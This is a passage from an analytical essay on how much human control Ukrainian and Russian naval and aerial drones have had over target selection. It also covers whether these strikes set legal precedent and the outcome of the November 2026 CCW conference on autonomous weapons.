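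The video shows less about control than the boats' own videos from 2022 and 2023, because it came from a camera overlooking the harbour and the drone is not visible in it. Kevlyuk believes Ukrainian hackers had broken into the port's security cameras and were watching live. If he is right, someone may have seen that the submarine was still at its pier just before the explosion, but that person could have stopped the attack only if commands could still reach the drone.

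People evidently chose the port and the kind of target. It is not known whether anyone was in contact with the drone when it headed for that particular submarine. If nobody was, and the journey did take a week, this strike would have the longest known gap between a human choice and its result, apart from the mines off Sevastopol. Sutton counted three submarines of the class in the base, and any of them could have sailed during that time and left its berth to another vessel.

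### Naval drones since 2024

Surface boats have kept more human contact than the Sub Sea Baby may have had. Six Maguras attacked and sank the missile corvette *Ivanovets* on 1 February 2024. In EurAsian Times' *Ukrainian Pilot Speaks Out On Sinking Russia’s $70 Million Warship*, a pilot from the unit said the boats were controlled through Starlink. The Independent's *Sea drones are forcing Russia to retreat* (2025) reports that operators of the Magura V5 and the larger V7 were still using joystick consoles nearly two years later. Software already helped search for targets, and the Group 13 commander expected future boats to "distinguish civilian vessels from military ones" by themselves and make more of the decisions.

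Newer boats also carry weapons that let them attack without ramming. The V7 can fire air-to-air missiles, and Ukraine says that a Magura shot down a Russian fighter jet in May 2025. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) has put machine guns on the Sea Baby. Its *SSU maritime drones target russian helicopters and aircraft* describes a night fight in Kerch Bay in which the boats fired at Russian aircraft and patrol boats, using guns with programs for "automatic targeting".

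That phrase could mean that the gun stays aimed at an aircraft an operator has chosen, or that software also chooses the aircraft. Defence Blog's *Ukraine unveils new Sea Baby naval drones* doesn't quite settle which, because it describes a later version of the gun as remote-controlled but also says that it detects and recognises targets automatically. "Remote-controlled" suggests that a person still fires, and a gunner shooting from a pitching boat would need automatic help with aiming anyway. But in a fast fight, a person confirming a target that software has found may have little time to disagree.

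On 12 September 2026 Ukraine's navy announced that one of its uncrewed boats, a Sargan-3000, had found an uncrewed Russian boat and destroyed it with a heavy machine gun. *The first USV duel* (2026) describes the gun mount as a remote weapon station, which a gunner normally aims and fires from a screen, but doesn't report who gave the order. Because nobody was on either boat, a mistake posed little immediate danger to people. The risk would be misidentification, since a small crewed fishing boat might look much like an uncrewed one from a distance.

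Ukraine has also prepared for lost satellite links. Militarnyi's *Maiachnia for Navigation in Black Sea* (2026) reports on a chain of radio beacons along Ukraine's coast, from Ochakiv to Izmail, that helps drones find their position and return when the link fails. The beacons make it easier to bring a drone home than to abandon it or send it on alone, so this technology for operating with less contact may also make attacks safer. It is unclear how far out to sea the beacons help, and they are hundreds of kilometres from Novorossiysk.

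The evidence on Russia is mostly about plans. Ukraine's military intelligence says the Russian fleet will receive more than 150 uncrewed surface vessels in 2026, and perhaps 230, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s fleet is set to get 150 uncrewed vessels in 2026*. The agency lists protected communications, artificial intelligence and longer range among Russia's priorities, and says sanctions make it hard for Russia to obtain links that resist jamming. That shortage could push Russian designers towards boats that need no link, although the agency doesn't say this, and the same shortage of electronics would make such boats harder to build.

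Ukraine's newest Magura, the V11, carries and launches other drones and can stay at sea for seven days. People may therefore have to decide where to send the boat and then make a separate decision about each drone it launches. An operator could be in close contact with the boat but have no contact with a drone it has launched.

No report describes one of these surface boats finding and attacking a ship without human contact. The clearest claims of that kind are about aerial drones.

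### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones two years earlier and had set them to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The account came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. He described the test at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

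By Kokhanovskyy's account, soldiers sent ten small four-rotor drones towards the Russian lines in what he called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024. The drones searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without human approval, with no communications link or video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Another Small Wars Journal article says the test reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

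People chose the area, and their contact with the drones ended at launch or soon after, before the drones had found anybody. Software then chose which individuals to attack. This differs from last-mile targeting, even if the final seconds look identical, because no person decided to attack those two soldiers in particular.

The instruction also did not allow for the distinctions the law requires. The law protects wounded or surrendering soldiers from attack, as well as civilians who have stayed in a ruined town. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a person, but that distinguishing soldiers from civilians was still an unsolved problem. The people who planned the test may have been confident that only Russian soldiers were in the area. If so, the lawfulness of the attack depended almost entirely on how good their information was and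 how long it stayed true.

The evidence is thin because it comes from one man, who was speaking to journalists about a technology that his industry sells. Kokhanovskyy said that his company had not repeated the trial. Ukraine has not confirmed it, and none of these reports mentions a recording from the drones, the names of the dead or a Russian account. Without video from the drones, it is unclear how anyone learned of the two deaths, though a second drone may have been watching the area. CSIS's finding that full autonomy was not yet on the battlefield doesn't refute him, because researchers could easily have missed a single test.

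Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and its military says it follows the law of war. The two Small Wars Journal articles describe Ukraine's rules differently. According to one, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which would outlaw the last-mile targeting its forces routinely use. According to the other, it prohibits only fully autonomous targeting at that stage, which fits Ukrainian practice better. Kokhanovskyy, who thinks the rules should change, is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step.

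The official position leaves room for experiments, since a state can test a weapon without fielding it. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until the summer of 2026, has said that Ukraine is testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. His statement makes Kokhanovskyy's story somewhat more believable but doesn't confirm it, because it concerns different tests in another place two years later.

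### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The best evidence of a weapon choosing its own target concerns a Russian drone. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, which looks like a large model aeroplane, exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. That August, Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times how Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators interpreted the wreckage (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

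They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station and that, once there, it was meant to find an exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. It never reached them because, according to The Insider, it failed to get around a nearby building.

The evidence for this account has several parts, and they don't all show the same thing:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. This is strong evidence that nobody was steering, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either.
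- Investigators found Jetson Orin minicomputers, which the American company Nvidia makes, in the drones. Nvidia confirmed the model from The New York Times' photographs. The computer is powerful enough to recognise objects, but so are many others, and CSIS found the same model in a reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses with people in charge.
- The computer held pictures of the terrain, which help a drone to stay on course when satellite navigation fails. They are evidence of autonomous navigation, not of target selection.
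- The software contained code that showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Of all the findings, this is the most direct evidence that the machine would have chosen its own target.

Outsiders have seen the physical parts but apparently not the code. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. The officials said their experts could read the fatal drone's computer because it was unencrypted. If they described the files accurately, the case is strong, and publishing the files or letting an independent laboratory examine them would make it stronger. Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, has an obvious interest in the story. But Bondar, who called the strike the first documented case of its kind, also thought the hardware showed that Russia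 was experimenting with autonomous AI.

AI's role in the deaths is less clear than headlines suggest. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says no human was in the loop. That is true of the end of the flight, but people had sent an explosive drone to a gas station in a city. The drone then hit a wall, so the three people died because of a navigation failure, not because software mistook them for a target. An ordinary drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. A pilot might have avoided the wall and struck the station's tanks, which could have killed more people.

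Kramer reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to have AI. An artillery shell or an unguided bomb falls without any information about what is underneath it, while a drone with a camera and software can at least make a decision before it strikes. This argument works only if the software also checks for reasons not to strike. Software that looks for propane tanks but ignores people standing beside them would hit the tanks more accurately without protecting anyone.

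According to Ukrainian officials, Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, against gas pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. If the officials are right, Russian planners deliberately targeted civilian objects, and the main wrong was a human decision made before launch.

### Contact at the choice of target

The table compares these weapons with the boats of 2022 and 2023 by whether a person was in contact with the weapon when its specific target was chosen.

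| Weapon | Who or what chose the particular target | When contact ended | Was a human in contact at the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats of 2022–23, in the attacks with detailed accounts | Operators and their commanders | At or shortly before impact, with some gaps | Yes |
| Mines that boats reportedly laid in 2023 | Nobody: the mines hit ships that passed | When the boats laid them | No |
| Aerial drones with last-mile targeting | The pilot, on live video | Possibly seconds after the choice | Yes |
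| Surface boats since 2024 | Apparently operators, with help from software | At or near the attack, as far as is known | Probably |
| Sub Sea Baby | People chose the port and the type of vessel; the rest is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters | Software, within an area that people chose | At or soon after launch | No, if his account is true |
| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | People chose the gas station, and software was to choose the object there | At launch | Not for the object |

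Weapons with the same amount of human contact can differ in how much people decided. Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters and the Molniya both flew without a link, but the Molniya's planners chose one gas station as its target, while the quadcopters had a whole area to search. The Sub Sea Baby could belong near the top or bottom of the table, depending on whether an operator guided it into the harbour.

In both the August 2023 attack on Novorossiysk and the strike on Zaporizhzhia, people sent a weapon to a place without choosing the exact target. At Novorossiysk, operators then chose a warship on live video after a superior had refused them a tanker. The Molniya used at Zaporizhzhia had no link through which anyone could request or refuse a target. A pilot watching its camera might have noticed the three people and turned away, or might have attacked anyway, since whoever planned the flight had already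 accepted a gas station in a city as a target.

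## Whether the strikes set a precedent

Whether the boat strikes set a precedent depends on what "precedent" means. An attack can give engineers and navies a design to copy. It can count as state practice, which helps form customary law. It can accustom armed forces to a way of fighting until nobody thinks it needs defending. Diplomats can also cite it in a negotiation, accurately or not. Evidence that an attack had one of these effects often doesn't show that it had the others. The Molniya hit Zaporizhzhia less than four years after the first boats reached Sevastopol, but that timing alone doesn't show that the boats began a shift towards weapons that choose their own targets.

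### A design for others to copy

Uncrewed explosive boats were in use more than a century before Ukraine's strikes. In October 1917, a German one hit the British warship HMS *Erebus* off the Belgian coast. A controller on shore steered it through a long cable, and an aircraft crew radioed directions. A century later, the Houthis hit a Saudi frigate with a remotely operated boat. Ukraine added scale and reach. With almost no navy, it used cheap boats to help push a large fleet out of its home port.

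Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025), an article by the defence researchers Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko, reports that the Russian navy wants to learn from Ukraine's experience and plans naval drones of its own. These will "apparently" be designed with the help of artificial intelligence, but that leaves open who or what will choose their targets.

A navy that copies the Magura can steer the boat by video all the way to a target ship if it also has a satellite link as good as Starlink. Without one, it has to accept a shorter range, relay the signal or rely more on software. The strikes clearly set a technical precedent for a type of boat, but copies could have more or less human control than the originals.

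### State practice and customary law

A customary rule needs both consistent practice by states and their acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*). In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice explained that habit alone isn't enough, because states follow many rules of ceremony almost without exception but only out of courtesy or tradition.

To argue that customary law now permits attacks in which people have only occasional contact with the weapon, a government would have to show that enough states had made such attacks and believed the law allowed them. The Ukrainian strikes are weak evidence that any state has made such attacks, because in the strikes with detailed accounts, operators selected their target ships on live video.

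The strikes can't easily support the opposite rule either, that a person must choose each target. They could do so only if Ukraine kept people in charge because it thought the law required it, and nothing public suggests this. The mission head's reason for sparing the tanker on the way to Novorossiysk was that hitting it would make Ukraine look like a terrorist. That reason concerns the ship and would apply equally to a boat that chose targets by itself.

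Governments argued about the strikes at the time, but not about human control of the boats. After the October 2022 raid, Russia called the attack terrorism, accused British specialists of helping and suspended its part in the agreement that let Ukrainian grain ships cross the Black Sea. Britain denied any role, and Ukraine called the Russian complaint a pretext. The Russian defence ministry described the boats as "autonomous" that same day but raised no legal objection to their autonomy.

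Russia also called the attacks on the Kerch Bridge and the SIG terrorism. After the SIG attack, Maliuk replied that such operations were completely legal because they took place in Ukraine's territorial waters. This is the closest a Ukrainian official came to stating a legal belief about the strikes, and it concerns where they took place. He did not defend the degree of human control, perhaps because nobody had criticized it.

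According to the Lieber Institute article, Ukraine said in 2023 that it was already using autonomous drones that hit Russian targets without human oversight. That is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official position that it doesn't field such weapons. The article discusses naval drones separately and makes no similar claim about them.

Other governments apparently said little or nothing about who controlled the boats. In its 2018 conclusions on customary law, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, said that a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

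Neither condition clearly holds here. States could have raised the matter when the CCW's expert group met in March and May 2023. But the fullest account from the Ukrainian command bunker appeared only in 2024, and a government can hardly accept a method of control that it doesn't know about. Governments whose ships and citizens were not at risk also had little reason to comment on the steering of a boat that hit a Russian minesweeper. Many of them supported Ukraine and would have been reluctant to criticise it.

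Russia's silence is more interesting, because Russia had every reason to accuse Ukraine of whatever it could. It may have thought that autonomy was lawful, assumed that people were steering the drones, or realized that a complaint would invite questions about its own drones. All three explanations fit the public record equally well, so we can't infer from the silence what Russia believed the law to be.

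The Newport Manual describes the boats as remotely controlled weapons. Such expert opinion can help a court identify customary international law, but only states can create it.

### What militaries get used to

The political scientist Ingvild Bode and her colleagues study a kind of change that does not depend on beliefs about the law. In a 2018 article, Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued that *norms*, shared ideas about what is appropriate, can come from what armed forces do as well as from what diplomats agree. Engineers decide which tasks to automate, trainers write drills for the resulting system, and crews learn what they are expected to check. Together they determine how much a person has to do, usually without public debate. By the time diplomats discuss human control, many governments own weapons that a demanding standard would rule out, and they resist that standard.

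Horowitz and Scharre deliberately based their definition of meaningful human control on the way people use existing weapons. If everyday use becomes more automated, a definition built that way can loosen too, even if no one acts in bad faith.

Bode and Tom Watts looked for evidence in air defence, where automation has a long history. Their 2021 report, *Meaning-less Human Control*, surveyed 28 systems and examined several disasters. They argued that computers had taken over more and more of the work of detecting, identifying and ranking targets, leaving people with the small but extremely difficult job of spotting the machine's rare mistakes under pressure. To do this properly, operators would need to understand how the system works and what is happening around it, and be able to question its suggestions, but often they could do none of these well.

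In one case, in Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute, trusted the classification and fired, killing both men on board. A person decided to fire, so the Patriot was formally under human control.

Bode and Watts's second report, from 2023, studied loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area before diving at a target. They catalogued 24 types and looked at the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers generally say that an operator approves each attack, but some of the weapons seem technically able to find and strike targets without one. Bode and Watts concluded that this makes it less certain how people control particular attacks. They also worried about a shift from targeting equipment such as radars to targeting people, and about the weapons' use in towns.

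One objection to this argument is that showing a norm has fallen requires knowing where it stood before. Navies were laying unsupervised mines more than a century ago, so human control has not declined steadily from a time when a person watched every weapon. The evidence from disasters is also selective, because successful interceptions and times when a crew correctly overruled the computer attract much less attention.

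The disasters also support different conclusions about automation. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. More automation, or at least a clearer display, might have helped. Air defence is also a special case, because states may accept a hurried veto against a missile that is seconds away without accepting one for an attack they could postpone.

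Another objection is that the public standard for human control seems to be rising, since far more governments now ask for such control in writing than in 2013. On Bode's approach, governments can endorse human control in general while treating the limited control in their existing weapons as good enough. This is plausible, but it makes the erosion thesis hard to test, because both silence and public support for control are then compatible with it. Its defenders need to say what evidence would count against it. A military giving up a useful automatic function because its crews could not supervise it properly might count. The Royal Air Force came close when it requested a Brimstone missile that let people pick the target.

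The thesis is persuasive about how limited human control can become ordinary, but less persuasive as proof that such control has changed what states in general consider acceptable.

The naval strikes poorly fit the pattern in Bode's cases, where a person is formally present but has little to contribute. At Sevastopol and Novorossiysk, people recognised the ships, discussed them and gave orders. When jamming disrupted the link in the inner bay, a vice admiral became more involved. If other navies come to see that practice as normal, they will expect several attentive people to be involved in each attack.

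The boats may have changed what planners tolerate. Planners sent them out knowing that contact could fail close to the target. After enough missions, they may come to see losing contact at that point as an ordinary technical problem that software can solve. According to the Group 13 commander, operators and AI were already sharing the work of finding targets by late 2025. But no public evidence shows that this happened because the earlier strikes had made it acceptable, and jamming is enough to explain it.

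Interviews in the Lieber Institute article suggest that the older expectation persisted in early 2025, more than two years after the first raid. A Ukrainian drone pilot said that a person "must identify the target first" before the software takes over. The commander of a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit thought it unwise to entrust human lives to an algorithm. Bendett and Kirichenko found the same principle in many Russian designs, where an operator has the final say over the target "at least for now". The retired Australian general Mick Ryan told them that he expected autonomous targeting, like social media, to grow too fast for anyone to regulate. If he is right, the Molniya may be an early sign of this, though it is an aerial drone, not a naval one.

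Mistakenly describing the boats as autonomous could itself bring about some of what Bode fears. If enough people repeat that autonomous weapons have been sinking warships since 2022 and that no government objected, someone who later uses a truly autonomous boat can present it as nothing new.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

States had a chance to settle some of this at the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states in a video message for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". He had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of the year.

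Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations on a binding instrument. By the middle of the week, campaigners had counted 98 states in support, as reported in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist more cautiously describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. If all of them are parties to the convention, they make up 77% of its 128 members.

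Fewer states had committed to a text. In September 2025, Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, over 70 states supported negotiating on that basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

Under the CCW's consensus rule, even a large majority can't impose a decision. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and that the United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. Citing Politico, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally to get around its veto. According to Jurist, Russia considered existing law sufficient.

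EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with some binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Several of the treaty's supporters made concessions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

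Early on the Saturday morning, negotiators announced a compromise. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Stanciuc notes that the decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument. Accounts of the decision quote no new standard of human control, so the wording of the expert group's September report, which refers to control and human judgement, remains the more useful guide to what states might accept.

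Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a significant step forward. Its foreign ministry argued that the need for consensus had ruled out an immediate mandate for a binding treaty, though most states wanted one, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty". A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said a binding protocol at least remained possible.

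The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and another campaigner told NPR that it was a "nothing burger". The mandate is progress, because states agreed to draft an instrument, while the expert group's task since 2023 had been to formulate elements of one. But the critics also have a point, because the governments most likely to build the weapons kept the option of making the instrument voluntary.

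Press accounts of the week often mention the war in Ukraine but never the naval strikes. Deen lists Ukraine among the conflicts whose drones "triggered" the call for a treaty, although campaigners have been making that call since 2013. NPR refers to civilians killed by semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and adds that humans remain in control for now, "albeit very remotely". A delegate may have cited the boats without any reporter noticing, but there is no public sign that anyone's argument depended on them.

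The proposed ban's definition would have made the strikes an awkward example for its supporters. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the ban as covering weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire, and in the best-documented naval strikes a human gave that order. An opponent of the ban could have answered the example with Ukraine's own account of the strike on the *Ivan Golubets*.

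### A warning or a misleading analogy

The strikes can still reasonably be seen as a warning, even without calling the boats autonomous. The campaign showed how a control link can fail where operators need it most, and how quickly a country fighting for survival will change its weapons in response. Ukraine had good reasons to keep people involved, since it depended on foreign support and often had only a few boats available. A state with hundreds of boats and less concern for its reputation might let them continue without human input.

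The strikes also raise a verification problem. A software update could, overnight, turn a piloted boat into one that picks its own targets, without changing how it looks. A treaty that requires human control will need a better way to establish afterwards who decided what than officers' voluntary accounts.

One argument against the analogy is that the targets differ. A warship is large, rare and nearly always a lawful target in wartime, and much of the sea around it is empty, whereas a soldier can surrender and may be hard to tell from a civilian. Even if software could safely identify frigates in open water, that would be little reason to trust it to identify people in a ruined town. Likewise, the dangers of machines that target people don't show that every boat with an autopilot lacks meaningful human control.

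The analogy could also lead to bad rules. Someone who thinks the problem with the boats was too little communication will want a rule requiring more frequent contact. Such a rule might forbid a boat from crossing without contact even if a human makes a careful decision at the end, while allowing software to choose a target as long as an operator has five seconds to veto it. Relying on the analogy would also give opponents of a treaty an easy rebuttal, since they could show that the main example was a remotely piloted weapon.

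In the Lieber Institute article, Bendett and Kirichenko ask what happens if one side restrains its autonomous weapons and the other exploits that restraint, for instance by dressing soldiers as civilians so that software that follows the law will ignore them. They consider a complete ban unlikely and put more hope in limits that states adopt for themselves. Until at least 2028, only such limits and existing law will govern these weapons, which makes what armed forces do before then more important.

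On balance, the boats are good evidence of the pressure to hand decisions to machines, but not that anyone had yet done so. The Molniya, the mines off Sevastopol and (if his story is true) Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters are better precedents for attacks in which nobody chose the particular target.
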